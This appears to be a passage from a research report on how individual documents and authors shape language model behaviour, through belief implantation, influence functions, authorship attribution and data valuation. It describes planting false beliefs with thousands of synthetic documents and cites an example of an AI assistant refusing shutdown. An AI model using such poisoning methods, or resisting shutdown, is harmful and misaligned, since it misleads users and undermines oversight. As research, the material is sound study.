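| Measure | Tests, using the cake claim as an example | Result after synthetic document fine-tuning |
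|---|---|---|
| Use in distant inferences | Write code for a smart oven; describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen; estimate a bakery's maintenance budget | Models generally relied on the claim, but less so for the most implausible claims |
| Resistance to challenge | Warn the model that its training included a falsehood; ask it to find the error in a text; have another model argue against the claim for four turns | Most beliefs survived, but the most implausible were fragile |
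| Internal representation | Train a simple classifier to separate true from false statements by the model's internal state, then apply it to the claim | The classifier usually labelled the claim true and the fact it replaced false |

The challenges matter because they revealed a difference between prompting and fine-tuning. A persuasive system prompt (instructions the model receives before a conversation) could also make a model use a false claim in related tasks. But the prompted model often abandoned the claim under pressure, whereas the fine-tuned models tended to defend it with details from the synthetic documents. Letting a fine-tuned Qwen model reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering made almost no difference.

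Results were less consistent for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements in a smaller Llama model. The classifiers detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a falsehood doesn't prove that the model treats it as false, since the classifiers may have picked up quirks of the synthetic text.

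Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for signs of disbelief more directly. They took Qwen3-8B's internal states from partway through its processing, translated them into words, and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". A fine-tuned model produced far fewer of these terms for the false claim in its training documents than for other false claims.

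### How many documents a belief takes

Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned 25 models on one false claim each, using 10,000 documents per claim. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents and found that models usually began to accept a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For the least plausible claims, acceptance kept rising as documents were added. The example author's lifetime output of 1.3 million tokens would make 2,600 documents of the same length (500 tokens), which would be near the bottom of that range if all of them were about a single claim.

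Sutradhar and Roger also report results for one to 500 documents per claim, but with a different method, which trains a model to accept any claim in a special section of the prompt. They tested it on 80 claims that were in none of the training documents, so the results don't show that a few hundred documents can implant a belief.

When Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but generated them from fewer distinct instructions, the models answered direct questions about the claim just as well but were much worse at applying it elsewhere. Documents worked better when they stated the claim plainly and agreed with one another on the details. Making them more realistic had little effect. By analogy, an author should probably apply an idea to many different subjects without changing what it means.

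### Whether the source matters

A well-known name may help an author less than one might expect. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the fictional people and institutions in their documents with famous ones, or removed them, the models' beliefs changed little. Rewriting technical passages in everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

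Models can learn to favour a source that has been accurate before. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions that linked invented names to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as source names. The first stage of training also included questions and answers that agreed with every definition from one source and contradicted every definition from the other. The second stage used new definitions from both sources, with no questions or answers to show which were right.

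Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new names more accurately if the reliable source had defined them. The effect was small but statistically significant. However, when the researchers simply asked whose name each one was, definitions from a new source worked better than those from the reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar preference when two fictitious news sources gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. When other training text supported one source 75% of the time, GPT-3 repeated that source's description for 92% of the chatbots on which it had no other evidence. The experiment tested only recall, and early attempts to get the model to act on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

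*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers a source's reliability from how well its claims fit the rest of the training data. That could explain why famous names made so little difference, since Slocum and colleagues' documents gave no evidence that the people in them were usually right. An author whose claims other pages often confirm might therefore have an advantage, but these experiments used toy data and did not test real bylines.

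### Beliefs behind first-person reactions

Slocum and colleagues implanted isolated facts and left open whether the method works for values. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* comes closer to testing opinions, because it trained models on conversations with liberal or conservative views. The political shift weakened on questions less related to the training conversations, but it still affected the models' behaviour on a test of gender bias.

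In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues used far less text. They chose six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable, and generated about 343 short reactions to everyday events for each. Somebody who felt incapable, for instance, would react differently to a late bus than somebody who felt capable. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

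The researchers fine-tuned ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion weights, and gave each a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item had six possible replies, one for each belief. The questionnaire covered topics that the training hadn't, such as how people explain events or cope with them. The models chose the reply that matched their training 31 to 41% of the time on these items, up from 17% before training.

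The training also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions could answer correctly, models trained on "incapable" reactions chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on "capable" ones.

The size of the shift depended on how the reactions were presented. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 22 points when the reactions were the model's own replies in a conversation, 16.5 when they were another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. A personal essay in a web corpus is probably more like another person's thoughts than the model's own reply. Mixing in reactions from a second belief also weakened the shift, and a web corpus contains the reactions of millions of people. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the instilled beliefs would survive contrary evidence or a long conversation.

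### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Nearly all these results come from fine-tuning pretrained models. The exception is a small test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who trained a tiny model from scratch on number puzzles and found a weak preference for the reliable source. This suggests that the preference doesn't depend on earlier pretraining, but it provides little evidence about a model trained on the web.

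The biggest difference is concentration. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, half of the documents in a short final training run supported the claim. Ten thousand such documents contain 5 million tokens, and in a 15-trillion-token corpus their share would be

5 million ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.33 parts in a million,

or about 1.5 million times less than half. Berglund and colleagues tried a milder dilution by mixing ordinary web text into their descriptions. Accuracy fell only modestly even when web text made up 80% of the data, but that still left a fifth of the training run for invented chatbots.

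Forgetting might be less of a problem for a claim repeated on this scale. If the 10,000 documents were spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, they would be 1.5 billion tokens apart. That gap is shorter than the shortest of Chang and colleagues' estimates of how long a model retains reworded text, so the effect of an idea repeated on thousands of pages could build up during pretraining. But unlike the synthetic documents, the pretraining corpus would also include pages that contradict the claim.

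Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on one narrow subject creates strong biases in its internal activity, from which researchers can work out what the subject was. Some of the change in behaviour after such training may come from these biases, which a few pages in a varied corpus would be unlikely to produce.

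Finally, Slocum and colleagues started with a model that had already been through post-training, whereas models are trained on an author's web pages during pretraining, before post-training. Experiments that add stories and articles about AI to the pretraining data match that order more closely.

Later training can turn a described behaviour into a habit, as Berglund and colleagues showed in a small experiment. They used reinforcement learning on a LLaMA model that had trained on descriptions of Pangolin, rewarding it for film reviews with a positive tone and ten times as much for answering in German. The prompts were in English and didn't mention German, but the model soon answered in German 88% of the time. A model that hadn't trained on Pangolin's description never discovered the larger reward. The description provided a behaviour for reinforcement learning to strengthen, but answering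 in German became a habit only because the researchers chose to reward it.

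## Fluency in the vocabulary of small communities

In those experiments, researchers planted the descriptions and claims on purpose. People who believe that a few writers already shape models usually point out that chatbots have learned the jargon of small online communities without anyone planning it. The usual example is LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI. Its members call the strongest version of an opponent's argument a "steelman" and use "Moloch", after an essay by Scott Alexander, to mean competition that forces everyone to give up something they value. Chatbots can use both words correctly, sometimes unprompted, although few people write for LessWrong.

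Anyone can confirm in a few minutes that a model is fluent in a small community's vocabulary, but it is harder to tell whether the model learned the words from the people who coined them.

### The size of a small source

In 2023, The Washington Post analysed the 15 million websites in C4, a filtered copy of one Common Crawl release that developers often used for training. The team reports on Storybench that the 1,000 largest sites supplied only 8% of the tokens. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) looked up his blog in the newspaper's search tool and found that it supplied 189,767 tokens, about one in every million. The blog ranked 106,649th, in the top 1% of sites.

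A one-person blog could therefore be one of C4's larger sources and still make up only a tiny fraction of it. But rare words, like narrow subjects, appear in few sources. If nearly all the pages that use a word come from one forum and its readers' blogs, that community supplies nearly everything a model can learn about the word. The C4 count is now mostly of historical interest, since few developers publish enough about their current data for anyone to repeat the count.

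### User names that became tokens

A few members of another small forum certainly did affect some well-known models, but in a way that had nothing to do with their ideas. Developers create a model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, before they train the model, often from a different sample of text. The usual method starts with single characters and keeps merging neighbouring pieces that often occur together. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, simplify this to a threshold. A string becomes a token if

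uses in one source + uses everywhere else ≥ threshold.

A rare string may be frequent enough to become a token only because one source repeats it, while a common word would become one without that source. Jain and colleagues therefore use rare tokens to test whether a dataset was in the tokenizer's training text.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found odd tokens in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. When they asked GPT-3 to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". It responded to others with evasions or insults. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, traces several of these "glitch tokens" to usernames on the leaderboard of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. Willison reports that GPT-4 was still garbling " davidjl" in June 2023, and that the token may refer to a member with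 163,477 posts.

The likely explanation is that the tokenizer's training text contained many copies of these names, but the model's training text contained few or none. The model then had a token for each name but almost no examples of how to use it, so the token's weights stayed close to arbitrary. Land and Bartolo (2024) provide good evidence for this in *Fishing for Magikarp*. For each model, they picked out the tokens whose weights looked least trained. They counted a token as confirmed as undertrained if the model gave it a probability below 1% even when prompted to repeat it.

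| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed, out of about 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, made from the same dataset as the model | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 |

The problem was smallest when the tokenizer and the model were trained on the same dataset, and larger when developers reused a tokenizer with other data. " SolidGoldMagikarp" was a confirmed case in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2, although all three use the same tokenizer.

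Glitch tokens come from a model reading too little about a word, so they are the opposite of fluency. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) contrasts them with groups of words that are over-represented in training and leave a strong trace in a model's output weights. An author who wants a model to use their terms needs those terms to be closer to the over-represented words. One of Rumbelow and Watkins's readers did find that ChatGPT sometimes treated the counters' names as numbers, and suggested that it had picked this up from the numbers around them on Reddit. If so, the model learned only this association from hundreds of thousands of comments.

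### Recognising an author from a passage

A model that can name the author of an unlabelled passage must have learned something about that person, unless it has memorised the passage. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B could name the author of 33% of the literary excerpts it was tested on. The model did better on popular authors (a correlation of 0.65), and the paper treats the result as a sign of memorisation.

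Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it, without web search, a list of candidates or writing samples. The texts had never been public or had appeared after a model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. The largest set was 15,136 confidential peer reviews by 3,342 researchers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model, for 5%. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, also found that open models did poorly when given only the names of possible authors.

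Recognition depended heavily on the model's familiarity with the author. Opus 5.5 named the author for 92% of stories by writers it had rated very familiar, 20% by writers it had rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by writers it had rated unknown. The ratings are the model's own because outsiders can't search the training data. They could also reflect what other people have written about an author.

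That is much less likely for the Reddit users in the study, who write under pseudonyms and are rarely written about. Fable 5.2 gave the right user name for 31% of recent comments, and for 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the past year. The model must have learned most of these names from the users' own comments. This is the best evidence in this area that one ordinary person's writing can leave a usable trace in a large model.

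Success also varied by forum, from 79% of comments in r/cpp, a programming forum, to 13% in r/AskAnthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest that companies may train more on programming forums because that data helps models with coding.

Both style and content can identify an author. Rewriting a text with AI only partly hid its author, because clues in the content remained. A reviewer who always asks for the same missing experiment is recognisable in any wording. But a model's ability to recognise an author isn't evidence of how it answers other people, since it could identify all of an author's reviews without ever using one of their terms.

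Some of the writing habits a model learns are shared by a group. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper describes how Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 words of an unpublished column. She then tried a Discord message by a friend who publishes almost nothing. Claude guessed wrong, but it named two of the friend's close friends who used the same channel. Piper concludes that people pick up habits of style from their subculture. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that sounds like LessWrong may have learned that style from hundreds of its members, with little influence from any one of them.

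A model's denial that it knows someone isn't conclusive either. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, reports that Claude denied any knowledge of him, a little-known blogger, but reliably identified his writing. Claude also identified another LessWrong member from a long excerpt of a post, but not from much shorter excerpts. In Desai and colleagues' larger sample, however, Opus 5.5 named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it said it didn't know at all, so Stevens's case is probably unusual.

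### Why else a model might know the terms

The most common reason models know a small community's terms is probably that the terms have spread beyond it, as "glue work" did. Goedecke gives two more examples from software: Foote and Yoder's "big ball of mud", which Jeff Atwood popularized in a post, and Joel Spolsky's "law of leaky abstractions". Terms used on LessWrong spread the same way. AI researchers borrowed the "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, as an image for a language model. By October 2025 it had appeared in a headline in The American Scholar, so a model that uses the image may have learned it from magazines.

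Developers may also train on some sources more often than others, as the difference between the Reddit forums suggests. In that case, the author's influence depends on the company's choice of sources, which could change for its next model.

Some developers belong to these communities. Staff who say "steelman" at work may put the word in the example answers or written principles they use in post-training. Developers of open models often release versions from both before and after post-training, which lets researchers check for this effect. If only the later version uses a term readily, post-training is the more likely cause.

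Fluency in several companies' models may not be independent evidence, since developers sometimes train one model on another's output. When Desai and colleagues asked models which company's system had written a text, the three best attributed at least 89% of texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. This fits Anthropic's claims that the developers of both models had trained on Claude's answers. Such training could also spread a term that one model uses often to other models.

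The chatbot may also have looked the term up or got it from the user. According to Astral Codex Ten, GPT sometimes refers Alexander to his own old posts when he asks about something that interests him. A web search could produce that result, and he is likely to ask about subjects he has covered. One of Piper's readers kept getting the names of writers he had listed in his account settings. After he deleted the list, Claude named Piper, so her result held up, but his first attempts would have misled anyone who didn't know about the settings.

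Finally, a model may guess a term's meaning from its parts, as it might with "paper owner". Anyone who knows what a straw man is can guess what "steelman" means, but the word "Moloch" doesn't suggest competition.

### A test with 20 terms

An author can rule out most of these explanations by testing an older and a newer model from the same company on 20 terms, half of them the author's own. Open models are the safest choice because the older one will stay available.

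1. Choose ten terms that the author first published after the older model's release and at least several months before the newer model's training data ended. The release date is safer than the older model's stated data cutoff because, as Desai and colleagues point out, a cutoff usually covers only pretraining. Each definition should include a detail that nobody could guess.
2. Match each with a term by a different writer on a similar subject, from about the same date and found on about as many web pages. Somebody other than the author should choose these controls, before anyone has tested them.
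3. Record how many of the pages for each term are by the person who coined it.
4. Use both models with search, memory and custom instructions off. Ask for the definition of each term in a new conversation. Then describe a situation that fits the term, without naming it, and see whether the model does. The reversal curse makes the second question harder.
5. Remove the models' names, shuffle the answers and give them to two graders who don't know which terms are the author's. A definition counts only if it includes the detail that can't be guessed.

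A term counts as learned if the newer model gets it right and the older one doesn't. Suppose the newer model has learned eight of the author's terms and three of the controls. If the 11 learned terms were spread at random over all 20, eight or more would be the author's about 3.5% of the time. With seven against three, the author would get seven or more by chance 9% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. With so few terms, the test can detect only large differences, and it can't correct for poor matching between the author's terms and the controls.

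| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The older model already gets many terms right | The terms are guessable, or older than the author thought |
| The newer model learned neither group | No sign of influence |
| It learned both groups about equally well | The author's terms did as well as others that were equally common |
| It learned more of the author's terms, but only those that other people use | The terms spread in a way that the page count missed, for example into books |
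| It learned the author's terms even where nearly all the pages are the author's own | The author's own pages taught the model |

Only the last result counts as an individual effect in the strict sense, meaning that the model would lose the term if the developer removed the author's pages. It would count even if the newer model had learned the control terms equally well, since their authors might have had the same kind of effect. To show that this author matters more than others who have written as much, a researcher would also need to find that the model had learned more of the author's terms than of the control terms.

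An author who tries this should pick terms they have used often. If a term appears in only one post, the model may never have been trained on that post, so a failure to define the term is very little evidence about whether the model can define the others.

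## Tracing a model's behaviour back to individual documents

The surest way to find out whether an author's pages taught a model something would be to delete them and train the model again. For one training document, z, and one measurable behaviour, f, such as the log probability of a particular answer, researchers call the result the leave-one-out effect:

leave-one-out effect of z = f(trained on everything) − f(trained on everything except z).

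The counterfactual effect described at the start of the report can also be defined for a single document. Measuring it for every document in a corpus would take one training run per document. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect from a single trained model.

### From retraining to a formula

Imagine that every training document has a dial that sets how much it counts, and that turning the dial to zero removes the document. An influence function calculates what would happen if somebody turned the dial very slightly, then assumes that a full turn has a proportionally larger effect. The calculation has three ingredients:

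1. The document's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how the loss on the document would change if each weight increased a little. It gives the direction in which the document pushes the weights.
2. The curvature of the training loss shows how strongly the rest of the training data resists a push. Weights move a long way where the curvature is low and hardly at all where it is high, so the calculation divides by it.
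3. The query's gradient shows how moving the weights would change the loss on the answer under study. The query is that answer together with its prompt.

Multiplying them gives

influence of z on the query = query's gradient × inverse curvature × document's gradient.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and both gradients are 1 for each weight. If the curvature is 1 for the first weight and 100 for the second, the influence is 1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 100 = 1.01. Nearly all of the influence comes through the first weight, because the rest of the data tightly constrains the second.

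Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scale the scores so that a score of 1 means one more copy of the document would raise the log probability of the whole answer by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. A score of 0.1 means the probability would rise by about 10%.

The influence function formula is derived for a model whose training has reached the single lowest point of the loss. Real training stops earlier, and many different sets of weights would do equally well. Adding a small constant to the curvature makes the formula usable anyway, but changes what the score measures. It now estimates how the finished model would change if it learned a little more from the document while staying close to its present weights and predictions. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect influence functions to miss larger reorganisations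 during training.

### Making the formula affordable

For a model with 7 billion weights, the full table of curvatures would have 49 billion billion entries. Grosse and colleagues avoid computing it by using an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer of the model separately and replaces the layer's table with two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces a trillion entries to 2 million. EK-FAC then uses real data to correct the curvature in each direction. In tests, it was about as accurate as an older method and orders of magnitude faster. However, the tests measured accuracy against answers to the altered question above, since retraining the models would have taken too much computation.

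Calculating the gradients of the training documents also takes a lot of computing. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimate that ranking all of a model's pretraining data for one query would take about as much computing as the pretraining did. Like Grosse and colleagues, they scored only a sample of the data.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a whole corpus using TrackStar. (This is a different team from the one that measured forgetting.) TrackStar compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, which is small enough to store once and reuse for every query. It also scales all gradients to the same length, because long, irrelevant pages otherwise tend to rank first. The index for 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes.

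A third approach calculates exactly how a slightly different weight on each document would have changed the result of training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, do this by working backwards through every step of the training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation per query is enough to predict the effect of removing any set of documents, and the predictions have been nearly perfect in tests. The method fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so its predictions apply to one particular run, not to the average run. It also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes, and *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the method's validity depends on the training recipe. Each new query requires working back through training again, so handling many queries takes a lot of computation.

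### How concentrated influence is

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to four models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. They divided the training text into sequences of 512 tokens and scored millions of them for each query. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total influence, depending on the query, counting only sequences that made the answer more likely. Grosse and colleagues suspect that these figures understate how concentrated the influence is.

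The highest scores roughly followed a power law, in which extreme values are rare but can be enormous. For three queries, the fitted curve was so heavy-tailed that its standard deviation was infinite, so searching more text would keep turning up bigger outliers. Even so, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no sequence scored more than 1 for any of the eight plotted queries. The model's answers seem to have come from the combined effect of many sequences, some of which mattered far more than others.

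The top 1% is also a great deal of text. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 29 billion sequences of this length, so its top 1% would be 290 million. The author in the running example has written about 2,500. Suppose that all 2,500 were in the top 1% for some query, that the top 1% held 52% of the influence, and that the author's sequences were average for that group. Their share of the influence would be

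0.52 × 2,500 ÷ 290 million ≈ 4.5 parts in a million.

That is 52 times the author's share of the text, but still tiny. The author's pages would matter much on their own only if they were among the extreme outliers, which is presumably most likely on a subject few other people have written about.

Sampling makes such outliers hard to find. A random sample of 10 million sequences from this corpus would contain an average of 0.87 from the author, with about a 42% chance of containing none. Even a sample with one or two would leave out nearly all of the author's work. The author's absence from a list of the most influential sequences is therefore only weak evidence that their work had no influence. With an open model, it would make more sense to score the author's 2,500 sequences directly, alongside pages by other writers on the same subjects.

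### From shared words to shared themes

The kind of training text that most influences a model's answer changes with the model's size. In one of Grosse and colleagues' queries, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential sequences mostly shared words with the answer. One, about Anglican churches in colonial America, contained the word "existing". For the largest model, the top sequence came from a science fiction novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert. Both shared the query's theme but few of its words.

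Grosse and colleagues found the same change for programming, mathematics and cross-language queries. If it continues in today's much larger models, an author's ideas could affect answers that use none of the author's vocabulary. Counting the author's favourite phrases in a model's output would miss this effect. However, a training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, which fits the reversal curse.

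Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC to compare the documents that influence a model's factual answers with those that influence its reasoning. They studied two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they scored 5 million documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical problems. The table shows how often a question's answer appeared in its 500 most influential documents.

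| | Factual questions | Mathematical problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| Model with 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

Ruis and colleagues attribute the larger model's lower figure for facts to its more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened. In mathematics, the highly ranked documents often demonstrated a method. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 problems about the slope of a line in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. Documents that helped with one slope problem also tended to help with others. Each document usually had less influence on a mathematical problem than on a factual question, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

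The sample might have missed rare documents that contained the mathematical answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because they found steps from many of the answers in other documents in the sample, and those documents had low scores. If they are right, a writer who explains a method may slightly affect many answers, while one who reports a fact may have a stronger effect on a few. They tested only simple mathematics, however, so extending this to a method of managing software teams is a guess.

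### Influential pages that don't state the fact

Chang and colleagues tested whether the passages that most influence a model's answer about a fact are the ones that state it. They used 5,415 facts, a model with 8 billion weights, and every passage in its training corpus, C4. They compared TrackStar with two ordinary search methods that use no information about the model. BM25 matches words, and Gecko matches passages by meaning. To check whether a passage affected the model, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and measured the change in the probability of the right answer.

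| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Ordinary search was better at finding pages that state a fact, but the pages TrackStar chose had more than twice the effect on the model. Many of TrackStar's pages made an answer more likely without stating it. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, one influential passage said he was born in Amsterdam. For the city where an Ethiopian named Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a Californian professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may have guessed Addis Ababa from the name. A few results seemed unrelated to the question, such as a podcast announcement for a question about Cadillac.

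Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller in current models. They also suggest that a model may learn very common facts early in training. If so, another page stating such a fact would hardly change the weights by the end of training, and its score would be low even if the model had originally learned the fact from pages like it. An influence score therefore can't be relied on to show that an author was the first to report something.

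### How far to trust the scores

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) concludes fairly firmly that they do not. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, after which it complied with about 90% of other harmful requests. When they tried to trace this behaviour back to the training examples, three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example as most influential no more than 7.3% of the time. Simply comparing the model's internal states on the training and test texts did so 97.7% of the time.

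Li and colleagues blame uncertainty about whether training had finished and errors in approximating the curvature. Their most basic objection is that influence functions measure changes in weights, which needn't match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful and on harmless examples moved the weights equally far, but only the harmful examples made the model unsafe. This objection applies most strongly to measures of how far the weights move, since the query's gradient is supposed to pick out the movements that affect an answer. The tests trained only a small number of added weights during fine-tuning, and none used EK-FAC, so they are weak evidence about pretraining, which newer work has tested more directly.

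Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find training sentences that were known to have affected a model's behaviour. They used small GPT-2-style models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text. For each grammatical pattern, such as the reflexive in "The boy hurt himself", they trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that contained the pattern. They kept only the test sentences that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because these showed that the removed sentences had made a difference.

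In most tests, sentences with the property scored higher on average than those without it. But the ten highest-scoring sentences often lacked it. The best methods did well on "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars", where up to 86% of the top ten had the pattern. For reflexives the figure was 30% with the largest training set, and for facts at most 35%. For the grammatical patterns, most of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy".

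In the Wikipedia experiment on facts, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, for example Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. This agrees with Chang and colleagues' findings, although the models were far smaller. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They warn that misidentifying documents could lead to unfair payments to authors, or to blame for text that did not cause the behaviour.

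An influence score is a reasonable way to choose which pages to investigate. Before claiming that a particular page caused an answer, a researcher should also remove that page and similar ones from the training data and retrain at least a small model.

### When two authors make the same point

Even a perfect measurement of the leave-one-out effect can mislead. Suppose Ann and Ben independently publish the same argument, and a developer trains a model on each possible combination of their work. In this invented example, the model makes the argument in the following share of its answers:

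| Training data includes | Answers that make the argument |
|---|---|
| Neither author | 10% |
| Ann only | 70% |
| Ben only | 70% |
| Both | 71% |

Removing Ann's work lowers the figure by one point, and so does removing Ben's, so neither author appears to matter when judged by leave-one-out effects. But removing both authors' work lowers the figure by 61 points, far more than the two points given by adding their separate effects.

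Influence functions have the same problem, because they measure the slope at the point where training ended. Suppose the chance that a model learns a term after training on n pages about it is 1 − e^(−n/20). With 100 pages, the chance is 99.3% and the slope is 0.034 percentage points per page. Multiplying that slope by 100 predicts that removing all the pages would lower the chance by 3.4 points, but it would actually fall by 99.3. MAGIC calculates the slope exactly, but it also extends it in a straight line, so it would presumably have the same error for a removal this large.

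Removing one author at a time can also overstate the authors' influence. Suppose a model makes the argument in 70% of its answers when it has read both authors, but in only 10% when it has read one or neither. Removing either author lowers the rate by 60 percentage points, so the two effects add up to 120 points, twice the authors' combined effect. The thresholds in the experiments on learning facts suggest that this can happen when two authors together supply just enough text for a model to learn something.

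One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. As Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) define it in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, a source's Shapley value is the average improvement it makes when sources are added in every possible order. In the table, Ann adds 60 points if she comes first and one if she comes second, so her value is

(60 + 1) ÷ 2 = 30.5 points.

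Ann and Ben each get 30.5 of the 61 points. In the opposite case, each gets 30 of the 60. But calculating exact values for ten authors would take 1,024 models, one for each combination of authors. The values also only divide credit, and don't predict what would happen if Ann's work were removed.

Sindlinger and colleagues' results show how much a model can recover from the text left after filtering. For the facts that Wikipedia covered well enough, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names, along with many that mentioned only one. Accuracy fell by just 3.2 points, from 20.5%. Of 3,221 facts, the full model answered only 261 correctly that the filtered model missed. Some linking sentences probably got past the filter, and the model could guess some answers from related text.

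Matlin and colleagues describe another case where removing large groups of documents did less than expected. A different team had used EK-FAC to find the documents most responsible for toxic language in a small Pythia model. Removing the top 10% reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting ordinary text. Redundancy may partly explain these small reductions, but the scores also failed to separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Suppressing selected tokens instead of removing whole documents reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

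None of these measures accounts for the possibility that Ben wrote his argument because he had read Ann's, just as engineers picked up the term "glue work" from Reilly. In that case, the full 61 points would be due to Ann, but showing this requires evidence about the people and dates involved, which the model's weights don't contain.

### One book and Meta's benchmark scores

The substitution problem affects a legal dispute about the value of individual authors' work. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books without permission. Meta argued that any single book had a negligible effect on a model's benchmark scores.

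That is believable as a claim about leave-one-out effects. A benchmark averages over thousands of questions, most of which have nothing to do with any given book. If removing a novel cost a model five correct answers out of 10,000, its score would fall by 0.05 percentage points, which would be very hard to detect. Suppose two training runs on identical data disagree about 200 of the questions, with each run equally likely to be right. Their scores would typically differ by about √200 ≈ 14 questions. It would take an average over 32 pairs of runs to reduce this noise to 2.5 questions, half the size of the novel's effect.

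A benchmark is also a poor way to measure what a model learns from a novel. Asking the model about the plot, or having it continue sentences from the book, would be a far more sensitive test. Llama 3.1 70B can recite a Harry Potter novel, for example. If Meta had removed every copy of that novel from the training data, the model presumably couldn't recite it, even if its benchmark scores had stayed the same.

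The effect of one book also doesn't show the effect of the whole collection. If the books are largely interchangeable, removing any one might change nothing, while removing all of them could make the model much worse. The whole collection may also have added little. To find out, Meta would have to train a model without any of the books. It could either leave them out or replace them with the same amount of other text, which Matlin and colleagues point out are different experiments. Replacement is closer to what a developer would do if it couldn't use the books.

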